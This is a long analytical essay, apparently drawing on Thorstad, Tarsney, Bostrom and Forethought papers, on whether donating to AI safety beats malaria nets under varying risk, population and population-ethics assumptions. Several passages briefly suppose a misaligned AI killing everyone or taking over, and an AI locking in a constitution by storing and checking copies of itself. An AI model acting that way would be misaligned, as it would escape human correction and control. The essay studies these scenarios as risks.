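| $100 for AI safety | 1 in 1 trillion |

The EA Forum entry argues that working on existential risk is not fundamentally different from voting, which few people call fanatical. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a one-in-60-million chance of bringing it about is worth $500, a good return on an hour in line. By Anna Salamon's 2009 figures, donating $100 to AI safety gave roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference, which is better odds than a vote. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor would have to give about $1.7 million to match a vote's odds.

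The comparison has another weakness. Gelman and his colleagues could work from polls and past elections, and voters together certainly choose the winner, so each vote is a tiny share of a real effect. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI safety spending as a whole lowers the risk, and some of it may raise the risk.

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for what he considered a fallacy, holds that people who work on AI and other existential risks shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts. One of his reasons is that some projects have at least a moderate chance of reducing the risk, and these will always be better than a project with a minute chance of the same benefit. Another is that someone for whom no probability is too small has become insensitive to the facts. He argues instead that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly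 kill everyone.

His first reason answers the newer mugger in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger appeals to facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. The descendant could reply that the money would do more good at an AI safety organization. But if he sent $5 there, he would be giving up his own drink for a chance of preventing a catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill estimate at one in 20 trillion. Yudkowsky's moderate probabilities apply to whole projects, and one person's contribution can still have only a minute chance of making the difference.

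Other supporters have made the argument that Yudkowsky rejects. Bostrom's 2013 calculation used a reduction in risk of one part in 10²⁰. No one could detect a change that small or tell whether it lowered or raised the risk. A person who acts on so small an effect relies on fanaticism in a way that someone funding a billion-dollar program does not.

Most donors are somewhere in between, and they have to decide whether to consider their own contribution or everyone's together. Suppose a thousand people each have $1 million to give, and all of them ignore chances below one in a million. Each donation has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so nobody gives to prevent it, although together they would have had one chance in 100,000, well above their cutoff. According to an EA Forum summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, longtermism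 can hold even if people discount small probabilities. The example suggests one reason: people can undermine a shared goal if each ignores their own small contribution. But that reason wouldn't apply if the whole $1 billion lowered the risk by only one in ten million, because the donors would then be below their cutoff even when they acted together.

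## What lowering risk is worth when risk returns every century

People in every later century will face risks of their own, but most of the calculations so far assume that preventing a catastrophe now secures the whole future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that counting those later risks removes most of the astronomical value of lowering risk now, and removes more of it the more dangerous one thinks the world is.

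### The simple model

Thorstad builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v. Each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 times as much as one century.

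Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which add up to v ÷ r. The action is therefore worth

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f doesn't depend on r, the size of the risk. If r is 20 percent and f is 10 percent, the action lowers the risk to 18 percent. That adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 2 percent, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth v, the value of one century.

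Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it by a fixed amount. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk starts at 0.2 percent, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20 percent, because a pessimist expects another catastrophe to end the future soon anyway.

AI risk work can still compare well with malaria nets under these results. If a century is worth ten billion lives and total risk is 20 percent a century, a $100 donation that lowers the risk by one in a trillion, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, is worth 0.05 lives. That is a two-thousandth of the value they get using their lowest estimate of future lives, but twice their figure for malaria nets. Their estimate assumes a cautious 0.1 percent risk from AI. With Ord's one in ten, and the same assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the AI risk, $100 is worth 5 lives. The simple model removes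 the astronomical values, but whether AI work beats the nets depends on how much the money lowers the risk.

### When later centuries are worth more

If humanity grows richer and more numerous, later centuries will be worth more than this one. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, models the value of the Nth century as proportional to N, N² or N³. Cubic growth would fit a civilization spreading through space at a constant speed in all directions. The table shows the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk in each case.

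| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth helps optimists far more than pessimists. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century. At a starting risk of 20 percent, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth about 0.56v, and even a permanent 90 percent cut is worth only 45v.

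None of these patterns includes the sudden jump that people who expect digital minds anticipate. By the earlier estimate, computers running on the sunlight that reaches Earth could support about 2 × 10²⁰ digital lives a century, or twenty billion times v. If such a population exists from the third century onward and the risk stays at 20 percent forever, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth over a billion v. So pessimism about risk defeats the astronomical-stakes argument only if the coming centuries are roughly on the scale of our own. A single large jump doesn't require the indefinite exponential growth that Thorstad argues against.

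### If the danger passes

Pessimists have another way out. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization first gains the power to destroy itself and, if it is careful enough, gets safely past that stage. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level, s. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − s) ÷ s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

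f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The second part is the chance that the action prevents extinction this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

If the same 20 percent risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, the safe future is worth 999v once reached. The same 10 percent cut then gains 0.036v from the two dangerous centuries and 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v from the safe future. The total is about 16v, or 160 times the gain without a time of perils. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the total is 160v, and if it is one in a million, the total is 16,000v. (*High risk, low reward* gives 160v for 0.1 percent in its text, but its formula and table agree with the figures here.)

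| Risk per century afterward | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. Both can expect a long, happy life if they survive that period. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens, and might as well enjoy the time left.

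A short time of perils also removes the paradox about pessimism. For a given proportional cut in risk, the larger part of the formula grows with r until r reaches 1/N, then shrinks. If the danger lasts two centuries, raising the estimated risk from 10 to 20 percent makes the cut almost 80 percent more valuable. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same change makes the cut almost 80 percent less valuable. Pessimists who expect the danger to be short are therefore right that a higher risk strengthens their case.

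### Why risk might fall

Pessimists mostly blame new technology for today's risk. Technology will go on advancing, so they need some reason to expect the danger to shrink.

Sagan and Ord hope that greater wisdom will lower the risk. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he considers two of the virtues Ord names, unity and patience. A more united humanity would have more reason to prevent extinction, since a single country bears only part of the loss. But China and India each already have more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. By comparison, a fall in risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is two-thousandfold. More patient institutions, such as citizens' assemblies for future generations, might also help, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

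Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument in 2020. In his model, a society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, C, and producing safety, H. The risk at any time is

risk = δ × Cᵉ ÷ Hᵇ

where δ, e and b are constants. If e and b are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources well therefore moves workers into safety. Under some conditions the risk rises at first and then falls toward zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

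Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it fits the risks pessimists fear most. The model's results don't automatically carry over from risks driven by consumption, such as climate change, to risks driven by new technology, such as AI and engineered germs. Safety research can also create danger. A system for deflecting asteroids could also send one toward Earth, which is why Ord opposes developing such systems now. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but every country would rather let others pay for humanity's survival, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on it.

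Settling space would protect humanity from disasters that strike one planet. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, because any threat would take years to arrive, but building them would take many centuries. If the risk were 20 percent a century until the colonies ended it after a thousand years, humanity would have about an 11 percent chance of surviving until then.

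### Whether AI is a special case

The argument that matters most to the case for AI risk work is that AI itself might end the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* addresses it only in a footnote, on the grounds that discussing it would take too much space.

The EA Forum entry *Duration of the time of perils* quotes seven reasons that the researcher Carl Shulman gave for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries. For example, cheap detection and sterilization would stop engineered germs, and small local supply chains could regrow after a disaster. The two reasons involving AI are that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

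Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as anyone has them. Much of the risk from superintelligence may instead come from the transition to it, as much of the risk of a space mission comes from the launch. If that transition happens this century and success ends the danger, N is 1 and the value of a proportional cut simplifies to

f × r × v ÷ s

The value of cutting the current risk by a given fraction is proportional to that risk. If the risk is 20 percent now and 0.1 percent afterward, cutting the current risk by a tenth is worth 20v. If it is 40 percent now, the same cut is worth twice as much. This answers a commenter on *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), who asked why longtermists who are very pessimistic about aligning AI don't give to malaria charities instead. Pessimism about a single transition doesn't reduce the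 value of the future after it. It would be a reason to give elsewhere only if the problem were so hard that money hardly changed the odds.

Success might not end the danger, though. Each new generation of more capable AI could bring the risk back, and AI that obeys its owners could help them build weapons. Shulman's AI police would need an authority that nobody could overthrow, and if that authority were bad, permanent rule by it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

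The low risk also has to last. If one century in every thousand carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, as a pessimist thinks this one does, humanity could expect to survive only about 4,500 centuries, even if all the others were perfectly safe. Safety work that only delays a disaster gains little. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo suggested that the easiest way to reduce the risk of extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026.

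### Three corrections to published estimates

In the paper on mistakes in moral mathematics, Thorstad applies this reasoning to well-known estimates, beginning with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, even if humanity stays on Earth. The claim requires humanity to last a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century could be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than pessimists' estimates of the current risk. He concludes that Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk, the risk over the whole period, is an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

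This is partly unfair to Bostrom. The donor doesn't have to lower the risk in all those later centuries, because later generations might do it. If there is a 10% chance that they will, and the future is short if they don't, preventing a catastrophe now is still worth about a tenth of what Bostrom said.

A commenter on Thorstad's blog version of the argument worked through a case like this, with a 10 percent risk in each of the first ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk in each century after that. Cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million is then worth about 390,000 lives. The commenter's figure of 1.4 million seems to be a slip. If the scenario has a 5 percent chance of being right, the value falls to about 19,000 lives. That is far less than Bostrom's hundred million, though the cut is a tenth as large as his.

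Thorstad also criticizes an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who in 2017 considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. They assumed that a population of ten billion would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the risk that something else would kill those people first. The table shows his corrections to one of their three models, in which the biological risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century.

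| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| 20% total risk per century, biological risk lower in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 20% total risk, biological risk lower in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% total risk, biological risk lower in every century | $18 to $50 |
| 1% total risk, biological risk lower in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

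He takes about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. The spending meets it only if total risk is 1 percent and the biological risk falls in every century. But the figures that miss the benchmark combine a very low estimate of biological risk with either a high estimate of total risk or a benefit that lasts one century. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six for total risk would probably also accept his one in thirty for engineered pandemics. The cost is then about $125 per year of life, even if the spending helps only in this century. Background risk matters, but in this example the spending looks poor mainly because a low estimate of biological risk is paired with a high estimate of total risk.

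The third correction concerns population. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people living on Earth at any one time for another 500 million years, which makes 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Thorstad replies that people have fewer children as they get richer, and fertility in most developed countries has been below replacement for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If the number is 30 billion, Greaves and MacAskill's $100 for AI safety would save an expected 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on malaria nets.

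Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too and their descendants may not share their values. He also notes that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't raise birth rates. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population for some centuries, but weak evidence about the next million years. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Mathers, argued that low fertility is unstable, since selection will eventually favor people who have more children unless something actively prevents it. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and face no clear opposition. Thorstad agrees that digital minds designed to value expansion would be more likely than humans to fill the space available. He says people who care about large populations might then put the safety of digital minds ahead of human welfare,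 and leaves readers to judge that implication.

### How effects on the far future fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether effects on the far future are so hard to predict that we should base our decisions on the near future. In one model, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life for certain. The second raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount, p.

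If it survives, humanity begins settling the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The model multiplies the value of each later year t by

p × e^(−rt)

Here r is the yearly chance of an event that wipes out the difference the money made, such as humanity dying out later anyway. Future lives count fully, but the chance that the action still matters shrinks over time. At an r of 0.000135, it halves about every 5,100 years. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so the expected benefit per year rises for about 22,000 years and then falls.

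The two ways of spending the money are equally good when r is about 1.3 percent a century, and the long-term option is better when r is lower. Thorstad then supposes that settlers take a thousand years to develop each new world before moving on, which slows expansion to 0.5 percent of the speed of light. With nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 0.145 percent a century.

These thresholds depend heavily on p. The first assumes a p of only about two in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that p is one in 100 million for $1 million spent on AI safety, which is 500,000 times higher. With their figure, the long-term option is better at any risk below about 45 percent a century, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Tarsney's model therefore threatens the case for AI work only if spending reduces the risk far less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

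Uncertainty about r helps the long-term option because, while expansion stays within our galaxy, a decay rate ten times lower makes the benefit about 10,000 times larger. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century and gives a 1 percent chance to a rate one-tenth of Tarsney's first threshold. At 20 percent a century, the long-term option is worth less than one year of healthy life. Across both cases, the expected benefit is still about a million years of life, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

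### How likely the safe future has to be

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes a similar point against Thorstad, who had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. A 1 percent chance of very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. In the earlier example, a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of one in a million made a 10 percent cut worth 16,000v. If that scenario has a 1 percent chance, it still adds 160v to the cut's expected value, compared with the 0.1v the cut is worth in the simple model.

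Thorstad answered in a December 2025 blog post, *The nontrivial probability gambit*. He says people can't assign 1 percent to a claim without evidence. The required version of the time of perils combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will drop within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and it will stay low without exception for a million years or more. He compares it to a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would probably give that scenario less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell replied that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and that the 1 percent was only meant to illustrate how expected value works.

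Yetter-Chappell is right that inconclusive evidence doesn't make the probability negligible. Thorstad's objections to the arguments from wisdom, growth and space don't support odds as low as one in a billion, and he didn't examine the argument from AI. But he is right that 1 percent needs a defense too, especially if defenders accept a similar discount for each new objection.

Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does 4 × 10¹³ times as much good as $100 spent on malaria nets, so defenders have about 13 zeros to lose. On the lowest estimate, defenders have only three. In a podcast interview quoted by a commenter on Mathers, Thorstad imagines defenders giving up eight zeros over population and nine over the time of perils, a total of 17, which would more than cancel even the larger advantage. If defenders' assumptions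 on these two points each had a 1 percent chance of being true, they would lose only four zeros.

Multiplying the two discounts also assumes that they are independent, which is unlikely. A friendly superintelligence that ended the time of perils could also make huge populations of digital minds possible, so anyone who accepts the first should consider the second more likely. Conversely, someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist loses the best arguments for both lasting safety and a vast population, along with much of the reason to fund work on AI risk.

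## How good the future would have to be

The second step in the case for AI risk work was that the future would be good. For the arithmetic to work, the average future life must be worth more than zero, but it can be worth very little. On the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's totals, $100 spent on AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on malaria nets. It would still do more good than the nets if the average future life were worth a thousandth as much as the life of a child saved from malaria.

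### What posthuman happiness was supposed to be

The writers who inspired the argument hoped for much more than lives barely worth living. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a posthuman writes to a present-day human who might one day become that posthuman. The posthuman asks for a cure for aging and, later, more durable bodies for minds. Other requests are for brains that outgrow any human genius and pleasure so abundant that people "sprinkle it in our tea". The posthuman also speaks for people who don't exist yet, who depend on the reader to create them, and says the only guilt left in Utopia comes from knowing that people could have created it sooner.

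Yudkowsky pictured utopia differently. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) advises anyone imagining one to think about a typical day there, long after people have gotten used to it. They would need hard challenges, new experiences and control over their own lives. They would do things by their own strength, without vastly superior beings taking part in the same activities. He also thought that changing minds was much more dangerous than changing surroundings. The letter too advises going slowly, but it puts redesigned emotions at the center of its utopia.

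*Fun Theory* (2002), an earlier page of his, raises the possibility that each equal gain in fun might take exponentially more computing. Suppose a human-sized mind has one unit of fun and each tenfold increase in computing adds one more. A mind with a million times the computing would then have seven units, while a million human-sized minds using the same total computing would have a million. On these assumptions, a total utilitarian would choose many human-sized minds over the vast ones that the letter describes.

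Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do once machines did everything better. In a review, Hammerton (2024) explains that even self-improvement would lose its point, because tiny robots could exercise our muscles while we slept and brain editing could replace study. Bostrom answers that such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could set us absorbing tasks, which he calls "artificial purpose". The Independent compares this to climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do. Bostrom also suggests that loving what is good might make a life meaningful even if the person produces nothing. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these compensations against the lost purpose.

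That gap does little to weaken the claim that such lives would be worth living. The more serious weakness is that these visions show only what physics and human nature might allow, while the argument needs a forecast of what will happen. The visions also disagree about which future is best. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future of rich and varied lives with one where a designer has found the highest-scoring life and copied it for everyone. Most people would prefer the first, but if only total wellbeing matters, the second is at least as good.

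### Whether it matters if happy people never exist

A good future is also not enough to make extinction an astronomical loss. In a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, Plant says the book's case rests on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Almost everyone accepts the first premise if it means that we shouldn't poison people who will be born in 2300, but far fewer accept it if it means that it is good to make sure those people are born.

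Total utilitarianism counts the happiness in a possible life as a reason to create it, just as it counts the suffering as a reason not to. Many people instead believe in the procreation asymmetry, which holds that it is wrong to create a life of terrible suffering but that nobody has to create a happy one. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

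Because the asymmetry ignores future happiness but still counts future misery, it can favor extinction even when almost everyone would be happy. Suppose 10²⁴ people will live and one in a thousand will be miserable, to the same degree that the others are happy. A total utilitarian subtracts the miserable lives from the happy ones and gets a future worth almost 10²⁴ good lives. Someone who applies the asymmetry strictly counts the 10²¹ miserable lives and gives the happy ones no weight, so extinction would be better. Less strict versions let happy lives cancel out miserable ones but never raise the total above zero, so extinction is neutral at worst.

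The main problem with neutrality is that it leads to contradictions. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, the same child with a better life, or no child. If either life is exactly as good as having no child, the two lives must be equally good, which contradicts the assumption that one is better. The usual response is that a life and its absence can't be compared. But then hardly anything can be compared with extinction, including large benefits to people alive now, because every choice on that scale also changes who exists.

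People who can't decide between these views may still reach the total utilitarian's conclusion if they weigh moral theories by probability. If someone gives total utilitarianism a 1 percent chance and thinks extinction hardly matters otherwise, $100 for AI safety is worth one life on the lowest estimate, still 40 times as much as $100 for nets. Greaves and Ord argued in 2017 that, as the number of lives at stake grows, the calculation generally moves toward what total utilitarianism and similar theories recommend, even for someone who thinks those theories are probably false.

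On some of those related views, a life adds value only if it is better than a threshold, and otherwise subtracts from the total. The quality of the future then matters a great deal, because trillions of merely tolerable lives could make it worse than no future at all.

The method also needs a common scale for theories that measure value differently. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper from Forethought, a research group studying the arrival of advanced AI, lists several. If the scale gives something small, such as stubbing a toe, the same value under every theory, total utilitarianism dominates because so much more is at stake if it is true. This kind of scale also brings back the problem of fanaticism. If the scale instead sets the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes equal across theories, a theory with a 1 percent chance of being true gets roughly 1 percent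 of the weight. Philosophers have not settled which scale is right.

Weighing theories also gives the asymmetry some influence. If both theories count a miserable life as equally bad, someone would have to be 99.9 percent sure of the strict asymmetry before survival looked bad in the example with one miserable life in a thousand. If one life in ten were miserable, being 89 percent sure would be enough.

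### If settlement spreads suffering

Those figures assume that misery is no more intense than happiness and that most lives go well. In a 2012 forum thread, *Astronomically astronomical waste* (Östman), a commenter said he didn't know if the strange, nonhuman life of the far future would feel more good than bad. Pablo Stafforini replied that the stakes could be astronomical either way, so he thought people should find out whether to reduce or increase existential risk, and then act accordingly.

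One reason to lean toward survival while the question is open is that survivors can keep studying it. But this helps only if the people who find the answer have the power and the will to act on it.

Pessimism about the future rests partly on values and partly on predictions about what settlers would do. Negative utilitarians and others with suffering-focused views hold that preventing misery matters more than creating happiness. In a 2011 essay, Brian Tomasik warned that settlers might spread wild animals to new planets or run simulations full of suffering minds, which they could do without being cruel. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. People might treat digital workers, who could be far more numerous, with the same indifference.

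A small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of a good future and a 5 percent chance of a terrible one. The expected value is negative if the terrible future is more than 19 times as bad as the good one is good. *31 Laws of Fun* gives a reason to take high ratios seriously: an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than anyone can give pleasure in thirty minutes.

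*Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation for that imbalance. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can never gain as much that quickly, so evolution made pain stronger than joy. Designed minds need not have this bias. The paper also predicts that more future people will try to maximize the good than the bad. This is a fair reply to fears of deliberate cruelty, but not to the example of the farms, where the suffering is a by-product. A better reply to that example is that advanced technology should make such by-products cheap to avoid, so that even a few people who cared could pay the rest to stop.

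Even a convinced pessimist would have only weak reasons to welcome human extinction. MacAskill (2026), in a supplement to the 2025 essays, thinks that if only humans died out, other animals on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. And a misaligned AI that killed everyone might spread through space itself. Extinction would therefore often change who settles space rather than leave it empty, so the pessimist has to ask whether the replacements would cause less suffering. Groups that prioritize preventing suffering, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, work on making the worst AI outcomes less likely.

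### Better odds or a better future

If surviving futures can differ this much, lowering the risk of catastrophe is not the only way to help. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and P₁ the chance if someone does. Let K₀ and K₁ be the average value of the futures without a catastrophe in each case. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action is worth

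(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part, the action's existential impact, is the d × V of the original formula. The second, its trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would look only at the first part.

The paper's main example is a strong world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century, and the government would reduce that to zero. It would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which lowers the value of civilization at all later times by 5 percent. If the future is worth 100 without the government:

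(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Maxipok recommends the government, although the world would be better off without it.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If terrorists would have the same 1 percent chance in every century, and the government would stop them each time, the odds of surviving six centuries without the government are about 94 percent. That is lower than the government's 95 percent, so the government becomes the better choice. The example still shows that the safest option can be the wrong one, though real cases of this kind may be harder, because a state strong enough to make authoritarian rule permanent could probably keep suppressing bioweapons too.

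Bostrom's rule could still hold if almost every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless, a claim the paper calls Dichotomy. No action could then make a future in which humanity survives much better or worse, so only the odds of reaching a near-best future would matter. The paper considers three defenses of Dichotomy.

Bostrom suggested in 2013 that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. On this view, a civilization that achieves even 1 percent of what is possible will eventually reach 90 percent or more. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to be tempted.

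One attempt to fill this gap is an argument from wealth. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but there is always more good to do, so very rich people with even a slight wish to do good should end up spending nearly all their wealth on it. Most of the cosmos would then go to moral ends. But some selfish wishes have no limit either, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People who spend their galaxies on moral ends could also be wrong about morality and, for example, fill them with temples to their god.

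**Value has a ceiling.** If a happy society on one planet is already close to the best possible, then most civilizations that survive might get there. This needs a ceiling at a convenient height, low enough for most of them to reach but high enough that we haven't reached it ourselves. It also needs an account of terrible futures. In the paper's "infernotopia", a huge number of beings throughout the solar system live long lives of agony. A decision-maker can accept this, or use a technology that will either end civilization painlessly before the agony starts or make the population of sufferers ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the painless ending has a chance above 90 percent. (The paper gives the condition as below 10 percent, which seems to swap the two outcomes.)

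Few people would accept much worse odds than that, so badness seems to keep growing with numbers even if goodness doesn't. But there are about 10²² star systems within reach, and if one happy system almost reaches the ceiling on goodness, filling all of them with agony would be about 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Anyone who thinks the chance of this is greater than one in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation, but maxipok requires the opposite.

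Perhaps one use of matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use. If so, a civilization that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it seemed. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* comes close to this view, holding that a future contains "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human values in detail.

The paper warns against reasoning from the fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most arrangements aren't cars either, but General Motors makes cars because people want them, so what matters is how people are likely to use resources. The evidence about that is thin. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus,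 and pleasure may behave the same way. The paper also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and ten years of feeling nothing much, apart from three days of the best experience possible. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so people who prefer the first option imply that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. The paper leaves the question open, since people may be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be.

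Even if the third defense is right about value, it doesn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups might divide the galaxies. If people who want to put resources to their best use control 30 percent of the galaxies, the future gets about 30 percent of the possible value. Small changes in that share would be trajectory changes, and nothing forces the share toward zero or one. This is the paper's most convincing argument, because it also counts against the idea that good societies keep improving.

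A defender of maxipok might say instead that only extinction has permanent effects. Empires fall, and even a thousand-year tyranny is brief on a cosmic scale. But this would mean AI alignment was not a priority, since a civilization of machines would continue after an AI takeover. The paper also doubts that only extinction has permanent effects. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking them for changes. Whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it forever, because attackers would have to come from light-years away. According to the paper, a lasting lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

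So maxipok fails as a general rule, though lowering existential risk could still be the best thing to do. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000. To match that, trajectory work would have to make surviving futures about 1/100,000 better on average for the same money. The paper gives no such estimate for any real project.

### How hard the best future is to reach

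Forethought's 2025 essays make the stronger claim that only a narrow range of likely futures achieves most of the value possible, a view they call "no easy eutopia." *Convergence and Compromise* compares the search for such a future to sailing for a small, distant island. Powerful people could aim for such a future together, or groups with different aims could reach it by trading.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will all end up with the same aims. Today's moral agreement is largely about things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. With better technology, a life designed for pure bliss and a life designed to satisfy preferences would grow less alike. Bostrom's letter and Yudkowsky's laws already differ on how much to redesign people's emotions. More reflection might not help, because views can keep diverging, just as two people who walk from the same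 spot are still close after ten meters but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

They are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a pleasant and familiar world while a few want to maximize total wellbeing, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. The fastest probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so the minority would give up less than a billionth of their resources by sparing ours. Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Superintelligence*, to turn most of the accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure. Baum and Owe (2022) develop the general idea in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, partly to avoid what they call "The Difficult Question" of whether humans should let something better replace them if everyone alive would die.

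Trade works less well between groups that want to use every galaxy in different ways, and it also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their galaxies. If suffering matters more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1 percent of its potential on average. These arguments moved him to between 5 and 10 percent. His supplement multiplies that figure, which he calls Flourishing, by the chance of survival:

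value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

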